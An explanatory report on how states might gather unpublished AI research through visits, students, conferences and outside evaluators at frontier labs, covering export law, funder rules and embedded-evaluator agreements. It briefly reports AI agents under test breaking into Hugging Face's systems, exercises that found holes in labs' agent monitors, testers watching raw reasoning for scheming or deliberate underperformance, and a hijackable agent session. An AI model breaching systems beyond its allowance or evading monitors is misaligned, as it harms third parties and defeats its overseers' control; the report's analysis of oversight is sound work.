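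Within days the organisers changed the link and apologised. NeurIPS blamed a misunderstanding between its foundation and its lawyers. It still refuses submissions from anyone on the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, or from people and institutions it reasonably believes are affiliated with them. NeurIPS says in *Institutional Eligibility* that American law forbids it to provide services, including peer review, to those on the list. Caixin Global notes that in 2004 the Treasury said standard peer review was allowed and objected only to substantial rewriting or co-authorship with a sanctioned party, so the legal position may be less clear than the conference suggests.

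Whatever its legal basis, the rule does little to protect unpublished research. It could stop a sanctioned institute from using the conference to get expert comments on its drafts, but it doesn't prevent a reviewer from passing on what he reads. It also stops everyone else from reading the institute's papers there. The conference has already lost at least one experienced reviewer over the rule. Jiang Nan, an associate professor at the University of Illinois, declined to review for NeurIPS in 2026 for the first time since 2020.

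## What do visits, placements and conferences give access to?

Someone who spends time with researchers can learn what they left out of a paper, while a peer reviewer sees only what they chose to submit. How much a visitor learns depends partly on how long the visitor stays and partly on which of the researchers' files the visitor can open.

Suppose a university group wants a fast way to find near-duplicates in training data and tests one idea a month. As in the late replay example, each test takes 20 experimental runs and one idea in ten works. The group hosts three outsiders: a speaker who comes for a day, a researcher who stays for six months and a student who does a five-year doctorate.

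| Way of learning | Talk or day visit | Six-month visiting post | Five-year doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | Slides, whiteboards and whatever is on people's screens | Weekly meetings, including the ones where a project dies | How the group picks its problems, and how those choices turn out |
| Asking | A few answers, from hosts who may be on their guard | A follow-up question whenever an experiment goes wrong | Little need to ask, because colleagues volunteer things |
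| Using internal systems | Normally nothing | Shared code, results and chat, often going back years | The same, for longer and on more projects |
| Joining daily work | Nothing | Enough practice to repeat the group's current method | Enough to run a similar group elsewhere |

The speaker might hear about one idea. The visiting researcher sees the group test six, which could save his home institute up to 120 runs, though he may leave without seeing any of them work. The student sees 60 ideas, about six of which work. But the group publishes its successes, so by the time she graduates anyone can read about most of them. Her advantage over those readers is that she knows the last few months of results and about 54 failures, most of them unpublished, and has the skill to run such experiments.

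Shared files can change this ranking. If the group keeps three years of records in a folder that every account can open, the visiting researcher can read about 36 more ideas in his first week. The speaker could do the same if someone gave him a login to print his slides.

CDSE's *Foreign Collection Methods*, a leaflet from the American defence security agency's training centre, covers the risk of foreign collection through joint ventures and joint research. Its warning signs include access to the local network and unrestricted access to the building. It recommends giving foreign representatives stand-alone computers and sharing only what the project requires. A stand-alone computer would be useless to most AI researchers, who need shared chips to train models. The nearest equivalent is an account that gives access to only one project's files.

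At a conference, a collector has very little time with each group but can reach many in a week. He could ask 30 authors one question each about what had failed. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center advises researchers to decide before they travel which areas they should not discuss, and to notice who wants further contact. In its companion guide, ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, tells them to avoid "oversharing". The advice to decide in advance is more useful, because the researcher in the poster example gave away the point about near-duplicates without considering whether it was confidential.

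### What the official cases show

The clearest official American examples come from defence. In one, an officer made three visits and kept asking about matters beyond the agreed scope. In another, someone with government funding applied to join a hypersonics research group. Sending a résumé, as this applicant did, was the most common method in the American defence count, and it is a request for a longer stay. The 2023 email about missile technology, described earlier, sought a collaboration without a visit.

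The officer's persistence would work just as well on an AI group, because each visit is another chance to find a host who doesn't know what the last one refused to discuss. But his hosts had an agreed scope, so they could tell when he went past it. Many AI groups never write down what a visitor may ask about, so a host can rely only on her own sense that the questions have become odd. The hypersonics application carries over less easily to AI because hypersonic flight has obvious military uses, while a method for cleaning training data would help a translation app as much as an army.

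A student can also collect information about people. According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, China's Ministry of State Security recruited Ji Chaoqun before he came to study in the United States, then assigned him to collect information on American aerospace engineers it might recruit. He later enlisted in the US Army, hoping to become a citizen and apply to the CIA or FBI. He eventually went to prison. Russia placed an intelligence officer posing as a Brazilian graduate student at Johns Hopkins University from 2018 to 2020, and had earlier placed another officer at Columbia. The agency says their job was to gather information on classmates, many of whom would later work for the government.

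In these three cases the agency describes a state directing people, which is much stronger evidence than a foreign scholarship or a suspicious CV. AI research was not the target in any of them. But a student with similar instructions in an AI department could still report who understands which method, who is unhappy and who is about to change jobs, without taking a file.

### The Stanford allegations

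In May 2025 the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, claimed that China was running a "widespread intelligence-gathering campaign" at Stanford University. Its article, *Uncovering Chinese Academic Espionage at Stanford*, drew on more than a dozen interviews with professors, students and China specialists, most of whom spoke anonymously. Unnamed faculty members said that people who did not work in intelligence were extensively collecting know-how there, particularly in AI and robotics.

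The newspaper described only one approach in detail, to a student who researched China. A man calling himself Charles Chen pretended to be at Stanford and contacted her on social media. He urged her to visit Beijing, offered to pay for her flights, sent screenshots of a bank balance, and asked her to use the Chinese version of the messaging app WeChat. He also knew things about her that she had not told him. He had targeted several students over the years, nearly all of them women who studied China. Specialists who helped the student thought he was probably an agent of the Ministry of State Security.

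In March 2026 Elsa Johnson told a House committee that she was that student. IBTimes UK's *Stanford Student Claims Chinese Communist Party Spies Targeted Her* reports that the FBI had privately told her of concerns about surveillance linked to China but has made no public statement on the specifics. The approach is more credible now that she has put her name to the account. A fraudster might also have shown her a bank balance and tried to move her to another app, but years of interest in students of China would be odd for one. In the published account, however, the man never asks for research of any kind, so it is evidence of an attempt to cultivate a student rather than to collect AI methods.

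The evidence about AI is much thinner. One Chinese student told the newspaper that many Chinese people at Stanford "have handlers" and "just relay the information they have", without giving an example. In another story, a student repeated a professor's account of a different student, who had supposedly admitted to meeting a handler. That account passed through two people before it reached the reporters. Neither story includes a method, draft or result that someone handed over.

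The newspaper also cited Chen Song, a visiting neurologist whom the US Department of Justice charged in July 2020 with lying about her Chinese military service on her visa application. It repeated prosecutors' allegation that she had sent a Chinese government body updates on the "nature, results, and value" of her work at Stanford, but did not mention that prosecutors dropped the case in 2021. Courthouse News reported that they dropped it after the disclosure of a report in which FBI analysts questioned whether the visa form's wording about military service was clear enough for scientists from Chinese military institutions.

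Prosecutors moved to drop four similar cases at about the same time, according to The Scientist's *US Moves to Drop Visa Fraud Charges Against Chinese Researchers*. One defendant, Lei Guan, had been a visiting AI researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles. Even a conviction for visa fraud would not have shown that he passed on anyone's research.

Stanford University's *Statement in response to Stanford Review article* (2025) says the university was looking into the reports, had contacted federal law enforcement, and does no classified or secret research. The absence of such research limits what a spy could take, but Stanford still has many unpublished drafts and failed experiments, which are not secret research in this sense.

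The Star's *Chinese spies at Stanford?* (2025), a reprinted South China Morning Post report, quotes Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official now at Georgetown University, as saying that open campuses offered little intelligence value. He said many Chinese students do fear that other students are watching them for the embassy, "but that doesn't mean those students are spies". The report also quotes Rosie Levine of the US-China Education Trust, who objected that the anonymous sources and anecdotes made the real risk hard to assess.

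Larry Diamond and Matthew Turpin, two of The Stanford Review's named sources, then wrote to the newspaper with Matt Pottinger. In *How Universities Should Respond to Chinese Government Interference*, they called the concern justified but warned that using the word "espionage" too broadly "risks flawed prosecutions". Pottinger and Turpin had both worked on China policy in the first Trump White House, so they were not inclined to dismiss the threat.

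Politicians acted before the evidence was settled. The day after the article appeared, Senator Ashley Moody cited it in support of her bill to deny student visas to all Chinese citizens. Later that month the State Department said it would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in "critical fields", which it did not define. In August President Trump said he planned to admit 600,000 Chinese students, more than double the number then in the country. The next day the government published its bulletin warning universities about research theft, as Export Compliance Daily noted.

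### What state-funded students owe their government

Scholarships from the China Scholarship Council, a Chinese government body, come with conditions. The Stanford Review reported that the council funds an estimated 15% of Chinese students at American universities, but gave no source. Specialists it interviewed said scholarship holders must regularly send "Situation Reports" about their research to Chinese diplomats. The newspaper also cites a 2020 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated scholarship agreements and found that applicants must fit their research to state objectives. Radio Free Asia has reported that students must pledge loyalty to the Communist Party and name guarantors, often relatives, who face financial penalties if the student breaks the pledge.

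These conditions resemble those placed on the scholarship holder in the American defence agency's example. Many funders choose research priorities and ask for progress reports, which a student could fill in with the titles of published papers. A loyalty pledge guaranteed by her parents is more worrying, because it gives officials a way to punish her if she refuses a later request.

That later request would count as tasking, for example if an embassy official asked for a particular method or for results the group had not yet published. The newspaper's specialists said officials do use the reports to identify and acquire sensitive technology, but the newspaper did not publish a report or a request. Turpin told the newspaper that Chinese authorities reward students who hand over information and have brought in parents "for a talk with the police". He knows the subject well, but he did not identify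 a student this had happened to.

One anonymous specialist said that some students send as little as possible in response to requests, some comply to keep their scholarships, and others collect as much as they can. If this is right, a professor who learned of a request could infer little about what the student sent, which might be a page of generalities or a copy of the group's code.

The other main argument for treating students as potential collectors rests on China's 2017 National Intelligence Law. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law". The Stanford Review concluded that this leaves Chinese students "no option" and applies wherever they live, although the text it quotes contains nothing about location. Ho-fung Hung, a professor at Johns Hopkins, also said the law obliges all citizens to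 spy for the state.

A narrower reading of Article 7 relies on the words "in accordance with the law" and on the next article, which requires intelligence agencies to respect human rights and protect individuals' lawful interests. Those limits are unlikely to reassure a student whose parents the police have just visited. But officials willing to threaten a family could do so without Article 7, so we can't infer from either reading how often they do.

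A university also can't use the law to identify which students have received instructions, because it applies equally to all of the roughly 1,129 Chinese students the newspaper counted at Stanford. The newspaper's own specialist said that only "a select number" were reporting to the party. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School argued that nationality or affiliations alone are no basis for suspicion. A student meets none of the three criteria for improper collection if she names her funder openly and reports only what her group has agreed to share, but she meets at least one if she hides the scholarship or sends the embassy a colleague's draft.

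### When an explanation counts as an export

American export law covers knowledge as well as goods. Under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, someone who reveals controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". It can happen through a conversation or by letting a visitor look closely at equipment or source code. The rule does not apply to foreigners who are permanent residents of the United States.

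A host who wants to explain something to a visitor can take the rules in this order:

1. Find out whether the regulations apply at all. They do not cover published information. They also do not cover the results of "fundamental research" that the researchers intend to publish. This means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no commercial or national security restrictions.
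2. If the regulations do apply, look for the technology on the Commerce Control List and check whether the visitor's country requires a licence. Technology that is not on the list usually needs no licence, unless the country is under embargo or the government has restricted the recipient or the intended use.
3. If the disclosure needs a licence, get it before saying anything.

The fundamental research exemption has limits that matter to AI groups. Results can still be exempt if a sponsor checks a draft to remove its own confidential information or protect a patent, but not if the sponsor can block publication. The exemption also covers only what the research produces. When a company lends a university its confidential training recipe for a study, the recipe does not become exempt just because the study will appear in a journal.

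The State Department has separate and stricter rules for military technology. DSCU (2024), a training chapter from the Pentagon's Defense Security Cooperation University, covers both sets of rules alongside the procedures for international visits and assignments. The academic who received the 2023 email would have had to consider the military rules before replying. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center said the information requested would have given the sender's country hypersonic missile technology.

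### One method at a university and a company

Suppose the group has found its fast way to detect near-duplicates and is writing the paper. A visiting researcher with Chinese citizenship asks how the method works. No sponsor has restricted publication, so the method falls outside the export regulations, and his hosts can explain all of it to him months before the paper appears. If he then emails the explanation to a ministry in Beijing, he may have broken a promise to his hosts, but he has not made an illegal export.

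A month later he visits a company that has discovered the same method and plans to keep it secret. A company's research counts as fundamental only if the company intends to publish it, so the regulations now apply. His host checks the control list, which covers the technology for making advanced chips but probably not a general technique for cleaning text. If it doesn't, she needs no licence to tell him about the method, unless he works for a restricted organisation or she knows that the method is for a prohibited military use.

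The same method is therefore exempt at the university and probably requires no license at the company. The company has to rely on its confidentiality agreement and on trade secret law, which makes it a federal crime to pass on a trade secret without permission in order to benefit a foreign government. In British criminal law, as the funding cases showed, the test is instead whether a person has helped a foreign intelligence service.

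If the professor sees the company's success and decides to sell her method instead of publishing it, the method becomes subject to the regulations from that moment. What she told the visitor before then was still lawful.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of the most capable closed AI models, but in May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The rule did not cover training methods in general. The department can add to its list of controlled technologies by regulation, so a company should check the current version before each visit.

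### What funders ask for

Funders' disclosure rules require researchers to name their ties, but not to limit what they tell visitors. A presidential memorandum of January 2021, known as NSPM-33, told federal research agencies to make leading researchers disclose their outside appointments, funding and participation in foreign talent programmes. Some funders' rules also cover visitors. The National Institutes of Health, for example, requires a professor to declare a visiting scholar as support if the scholar works on her research and is paid by someone else. This could reveal who pays the scholar, if the scholar tells the professor the truth.

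The National Counterintelligence and Security Center points out that lead researchers generally do not have to list everyone who will work on a project, although a junior member may have the same access as the professor. The agency also cites three American universities that paid more than $300,000, $500,000 and more than $700,000 in 2024 because they had failed to disclose researchers' foreign funding on grant applications. In one case the funding came from the Chinese company Huawei. The agency does not say that any research was lost in these cases.

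The rules on defence grants have become tighter in 2026. The Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, updated its guide to security reviews of fundamental research proposals after a memorandum of 7 January. Its offices must check every year that no participant named in a project's progress report belongs to a "malign" foreign talent programme. This partly closes the gap, since a progress report may name junior researchers or visitors whom the original application did not. UCSF's *DoD Research Security Requirements*, a university compliance page, lists other measures from January, including extra spot checks on grants, more training for reviewers, a standard way to report foreign support and, where practicable, automated monitoring.

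In July the department also published a new list of foreign institutions that it considers a risk to government-funded research. The list names 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, according to Thomson Reuters' *United States issues updated Section 1286 list of foreign institutions* (2026). Congress has required the department to notify people it suspects of knowingly working with listed institutions and to let them appeal, according to a summary from AAU, an association of leading American research universities.

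These disclosure rules and checks apply to research funded by the American government. A professor with a defence grant may have to declare the visiting researcher's scholarship, and an official may check the visitor's name a year later. The company he visited next takes no federal research money, so no funder will ask it who paid for his trip.

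## What do frontier labs show to outside researchers?

The company that the visiting researcher went to next had to decide for itself whether to let him in and what to show him. Frontier labs make many such decisions, because they often want outsiders to study, test or help develop their models. One reason, given in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that the company, which develops the Claude models, wants to be publicly accountable for its safety decisions but can't publish all the relevant information. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows the information to a few evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

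Frontier labs deliberately create exposure when they show unpublished work to outside researchers. Exposure here means the unpublished knowledge that outsiders could pass on, given who they are, what they see and how long they see it. It is not evidence that anyone has passed anything on.

### The forms of access

Most outside researchers use the same models as paying customers, sometimes with free credits, and never enter a lab. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, for example, has offered up to $1,000 of model use to applicants with a suitable project. Researchers with this kind of access learn no unpublished techniques unless they can work them out from the model's answers.

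Fellowships and residencies can differ a good deal. Anthropic's fellows are not employees. They spend some months on a project with a mentor from the company, mostly use public models and outside computers, and aim to publish a paper. They might hear about a mentor's unpublished idea. OpenAI's residents are salaried employees for six months and can work with internal code.

Joint papers vary even more in what the company shares. A professor may need only a public model, or the company may share unreleased results under an agreement written for the project. Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI to study how a model's tendencies change during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results. A university group doing a similar study would need versions of the model that the public never receives.

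Companies also let outsiders test models before release. OpenAI wrote in survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) as well as the final candidates. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it gives testers models meant for release by default, but may add non-public information or a version without the usual refusals when a test requires more.

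These testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI must approve what they publish. Its sample contract covers "programming techniques" and any other research information that a tester "has or obtains access" to, which includes information the tester was never supposed to see. Under another excerpt, the duty of confidence ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential as long as they remain trade secrets.

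| Form of access | Who enters | What they see | How long | Agreement | Vetting disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research credits | Academics and independent researchers | A public model's answers | Until the credits run out | Ordinary terms of use | A project application |
| Fellowship | Early-career researchers | Mostly public models; a mentor's advice | Some months | A fellowship contract | Applications and interviews |
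| Residency | People moving into AI research | Internal work, as employees | Six months at OpenAI | An employment contract | Ordinary recruitment |
| Joint university paper | Professors and students | Anything from a public model to unreleased results | Months or years | Varies by project | Varies; rarely published |
| Testing before release | Specialist organisations and government institutes | Early models, sometimes with hidden reasoning or without safeguards | Usually days or weeks | Non-disclosure agreement; OpenAI approves publications | Security controls on access |
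| Incident investigation (Hugging Face, 2026) | Three researchers | Records of what AI agents did | Six days on site | Arranged for the incident | Not stated |
| Embedding at Anthropic | Six METR employees | Internal systems, with some exclusions | From October 2026 | Binding confidentiality; no veto over findings | Tests of expertise and independence |
| Embedding at OpenAI | Staff of four organisations | Selected models, code, data and records | Six weeks (Transluce); four months (Apollo) | Agreed scope; redactions | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff individually |

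The vetting that companies disclose mostly covers competence, conflicts of interest and computer security, and rarely an outsider's ties to a foreign state. Companies may check these ties privately, and they have good reason not to publish details that could help a collector pass. But readers can't tell from the published terms whether a lab checks its fellows more or less thoroughly than its evaluators.

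### From a model's behaviour to its training

A researcher can learn how a model behaves by querying it, but one who works beside its developers can also learn how they made it. If a model were trained with a hypothetical technique called "late replay", a tester who asked it a million questions might find that it handles long documents unusually well, but not why. A colleague who sat among the developers might learn the reason in casual conversation.

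Outside researchers can learn about a lab's methods from documents, without working alongside its staff. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and modify, OpenAI ran experiments to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it through further training. It asked outside assessors to review the experiments and, over several weeks, gave them records of the tests and details of its training approach.

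Reviewers can also ask questions. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, received unredacted internal material and written answers, and interviewed key employees. Such an interview could reveal as much as the hour's conversation with the researcher behind late replay, although METR's questions were about risk rather than how to build a better model.

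Government testers sometimes learn about a product's design as well. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. This helped the testers understand the system's architecture, and they later found two vulnerabilities that an attacker could have combined with another technique to take control of the agent's session. What they learned about the system around the model would be useful to an attacker, but it would not explain how to train the model.

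Hidden reasoning is harder to classify. Companies usually show customers only a summary of what a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI has given some testers the full text, or raw chain of thought, so they can notice when a model is deliberately underperforming or scheming. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to the raw chain of thought of its most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

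Reading the raw text is still a way of studying the model's behaviour, because the model produced it. A reader who notices the model repeatedly predicting how a grader will score it might infer something about what training rewarded. She would learn nothing about near-duplicates in the training data, because the model has no information about how its developers cleaned that data.

A rival could use 100,000 raw chains of thought for distillation, and they would probably be worth more to it than anything an outside researcher could remember from reading them. How much a lab exposes by showing her a model's hidden reasoning therefore depends heavily on whether she can download it.

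"Training logs" can mean several things, some much more revealing than others. A reinforcement learning record may contain a task, the model's attempt and the score it received. Thousands of these records show what the lab trains its model to do and what it counts as success, which a rival could imitate. They don't show the training program's settings. A single chart of those settings could reveal when late replay begins.

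Even a tester who can only ask questions may learn about training if she can question several checkpoints. Suppose she has five from the first, longest stage of training. She takes passages from public web pages that the earliest checkpoint completes correctly about a third of the time, and gives the same passages to the other four:

| Share of training completed | Passages completed correctly |
|---|---|
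| 60% | 31% |
| 70% | 32% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 58% |
| 100% | 74% |

The jump after 80% suggests that the lab did something with these documents in the last fifth of training. She has found the core idea of late replay and when it starts, but not how the lab chooses the documents. With only the finished model, she would have seen the 74% and had no reason to think it unusual.

### What the Hugging Face investigators saw

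In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR employees and one researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had only two days on site at first, and six in total after two further invitations. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so its criticism calls for some caution, but either side could correct the length of the visits if it were wrong.

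The investigators' report, published in August, covered how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together, so the relevant records were mainly about behaviour. Such records can still reveal details of the lab's work, such as which tools its agents use and how it sets up and scores a test. But an investigator would not need the training recipe to establish what the agents had done to Hugging Face.

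If all three investigators were there every day, they spent 18 person-days on site. Apollo's six people will spend four months at OpenAI, or roughly 500 person-days. Judged only by time on site, the investigation created far less exposure than Apollo's stay will.

Time is becoming a poorer measure, though, because an investigator no longer has to read everything herself. There was so much material that the team had to "heavily delegate" its analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. These flaws were a serious problem for the investigation, but someone hunting for a secret could tolerate more of them, since she would need only one useful result and could check it herself. The lab's best protection would be to limit which files the agents could search and log their queries.

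Other short visits tested the labs' defences. METR sent an employee to Anthropic for three weeks to test the systems that monitor AI agents inside the company, and published the results in March 2026. In October it published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, where one of its employees and one from Redwood had also spent three weeks. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. A thief might use these findings to avoid detection, so they are sensitive even though they wouldn't help a rival train a better model.

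### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months while employed by another organisation.

The argument for embedding evaluators is that testing a finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. It also notes that many risks depend on a company's procedures and monitoring as much as on the model. Evaluators can't examine those by asking the model questions, so the company has to show them more than older forms of testing required.

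Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

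Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. But Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when they matter enough to an assessment. It also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

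Neither report lists training methods among the exclusions, though the lists may not be complete. Anthropic also considers access to training part of what an evaluator needs. A METR evaluator could therefore plausibly learn about late replay if Anthropic had discovered it, whereas a new attention mechanism would be off limits by default. Withholding the architecture is sensible because a compact design can leak in conversation, but late replay can also be described in one sentence.

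METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. METR is in the highest tier, which has similar publication rights and the deepest access.

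### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on the evaluation: checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and discussions with staff. Together, these could reveal almost every kind of unpublished research, but no single assessor gets all of them without limits.

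OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research are among the most detailed. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the team will see relevant code, datasets and reinforcement learning runs, with the runs' rewards and any available reasoning. The team can also query intermediate checkpoints. Its access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI may withhold material to protect its intellectual property.

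*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the conditions under which Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can also explain publicly how these limits affected its conclusions.

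Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller project that starts in early December and gives the nonprofit six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's staff can read raw chains of thought, selected alignment evaluations, safety documents and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. They can't publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI can request redactions, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

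METR plans two assessments of OpenAI. In the first phase of one, it will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using samples of checkpoints, training records and monitoring data. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Late replay belongs to a stage before reinforcement learning, so this access alone would not reveal the jump in the table of checkpoints. The other assessment will examine OpenAI's monitoring. According to Mother Jones, the scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

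Goodfire will instead analyse the internal workings of OpenAI's models, monitor training runs and help find the causes of unwanted behaviour. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. People who help debug a training run may well need to know more about how it works than people who judge its safety.

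Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but argued that it did not meet Altman's September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors could not read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

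EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Nightingale researchers were warning that OpenAI's limits on access might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. The same limits also reduce how much confidential information outsiders see. Slack messages could show an assessor what employees worry about, but also failed experiments, next year's plans and who is thinking of leaving.

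NDTV also reports that both companies had sought significant control over publications because they feared findings could reveal trade secrets. Redactions can keep a secret out of a report, but the evaluator who wrote the report still knows it, so her access matters more than her publications to a state that collects research through contact.

### Counting exposure

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab has 40 remote fellows who each learn one unpublished technique, and five embedded evaluators who each see 30. Multiplying people by techniques gives 40 person-technique pairs for the fellows and 150 for the evaluators. By this count, the evaluators create almost four times as much exposure, but small changes in the assumptions can reverse the ranking.

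| Assumption | What the row counts | 40 fellows | 5 evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the example | Pairs | 40 | 150 |
| Fellows learn different techniques; evaluators all see the same 30 | Different techniques | 40 | 30 |
| Evaluators stay 6 weeks instead of 18 and see a third as much | Pairs | 40 | 50 |
| 1 fellow in 100 would pass on what they know, but only 1 evaluator in 1,000 | Expected number of pairs passed on | 0.4 | 0.15 |
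| A fellow's technique saves a rival 1 experimental run; an evaluator's saves 20 | Pairs weighted by runs saved | 40 | 3,000 |
| A fellow's technique saves a rival 20 runs; an evaluator's saves 1 | Pairs weighted by runs saved | 800 | 150 |

The second row shows that the number of pairs is different from the number of secrets. If five people know the same technique, a collector could ask any of them but would learn only one technique. Together, the fellows know a wider range of things, so a collector who somehow reached everyone would learn more from the fellows.

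If careful vetting makes an evaluator one-tenth as likely as a fellow to pass something on, the lab should expect to lose less through the evaluators. There would be about a one in three chance that at least one of the 40 fellows passes on a technique. The chance that at least one of the five evaluators does so would be only about one in 200, but that person could pass on all 30. A lab might reasonably worry more about the evaluators, even though the expected loss through them is smaller. Nobody has published real probabilities for either group, so a lab would have to guess them.

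The time outside researchers spend at a lab affects how well they know each technique as well as how many they see. A fellow who spends 18 weeks on one technique may be able to reproduce it anywhere. An evaluator who divides the same 18 weeks among 30 techniques has three working days for each, and may remember little more than the core idea. How long a technique stays secret also matters. If the fellow publishes her technique at the end of the project, it no longer counts as unpublished research, while the evaluator's techniques may stay secret for years.

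The value of what each person sees is probably hardest to estimate. An evaluator who studies monitoring systems could see 30 techniques that a rival would hardly use, because they make models easier to supervise rather than more capable. But if one of the 30 is late replay, that one could help the rival more than the other 29 combined. A lab could weight its own count by value, since it knows which techniques it depends on, but outsiders can't do this for Anthropic or OpenAI from the published terms.

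### Employees and contractors usually see more

If the same lab employs 1,000 researchers and engineers who each know 50 unpublished techniques, that makes 50,000 pairs of a person and a technique they know. The five evaluators add 0.3% to that total, and the 40 fellows add less than 0.1%. Even METR's access at Anthropic resembles that of the company's risk assessment teams, who may know much less about training than the people who train the models.

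Employees also know the techniques better than outside evaluators do, because they use them every day. Excluding every outside evaluator would remove little of a lab's exposure to state collection.

Contractors are harder to classify because their numbers and access vary so much. Someone who writes mathematics problems for a model's training may know nothing about the training program but a great deal about which skills the lab wants to improve. An engineer who maintains the lab's computers may have access to the code. A lab would therefore learn very little by adding contractors to the count as a single group.

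Evaluators remain employed by an outside organisation, which may work with several competing labs. METR has had staff inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a collector who gained access to METR might learn about both. METR separates its embedded team from its other researchers, which limits this risk if people maintain the separation in conversation as well as on their computers. OpenAI's rules for its assessors also include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

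Hackers can also target the organizations that employ evaluators. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. When evaluators work only on a lab's devices, an attacker who breaks into their employer's network finds fewer of the lab's files, but the evaluators still remember what they have read.

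## What AI research is known to have been lost this way?

An outside evaluator who remembers a lab's methods increases the risk of a leak, but the lab loses nothing unless she passes them on. Four questions help to decide whether a public case shows a state collecting AI research through contact. Was the material unpublished AI research? Did it pass through outside collaboration or academic contact, rather than an employee's theft or a break-in? Was a state behind it? Did anyone use it? Research can be lost even if no one is known to have used it, but the harm depends on what the recipient does with it.

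In the table, "proven" means that a guilty plea, a conviction that still stands or a public document establishes the point. "Alleged" means an agency, a prosecutor or a news outlet has made the claim but outsiders can't check it. "Unknown" means there is no good public evidence either way.

| Case | Unpublished AI research? | Outside collaboration or academic contact? | State link? | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
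| Linwei Ding, Google engineer | Proven, for computing systems rather than training methods | No, he was an employee | Alleged; a judge found the evidence insufficient | Unknown |
| Peter Kisang Kim, Broadcom engineer | No, other trade secrets | No, he was an employee | Unknown | Proven |
| Dickson Yeo's fake consultancy | No, he targeted government and military staff | Proven | Proven | Unknown |
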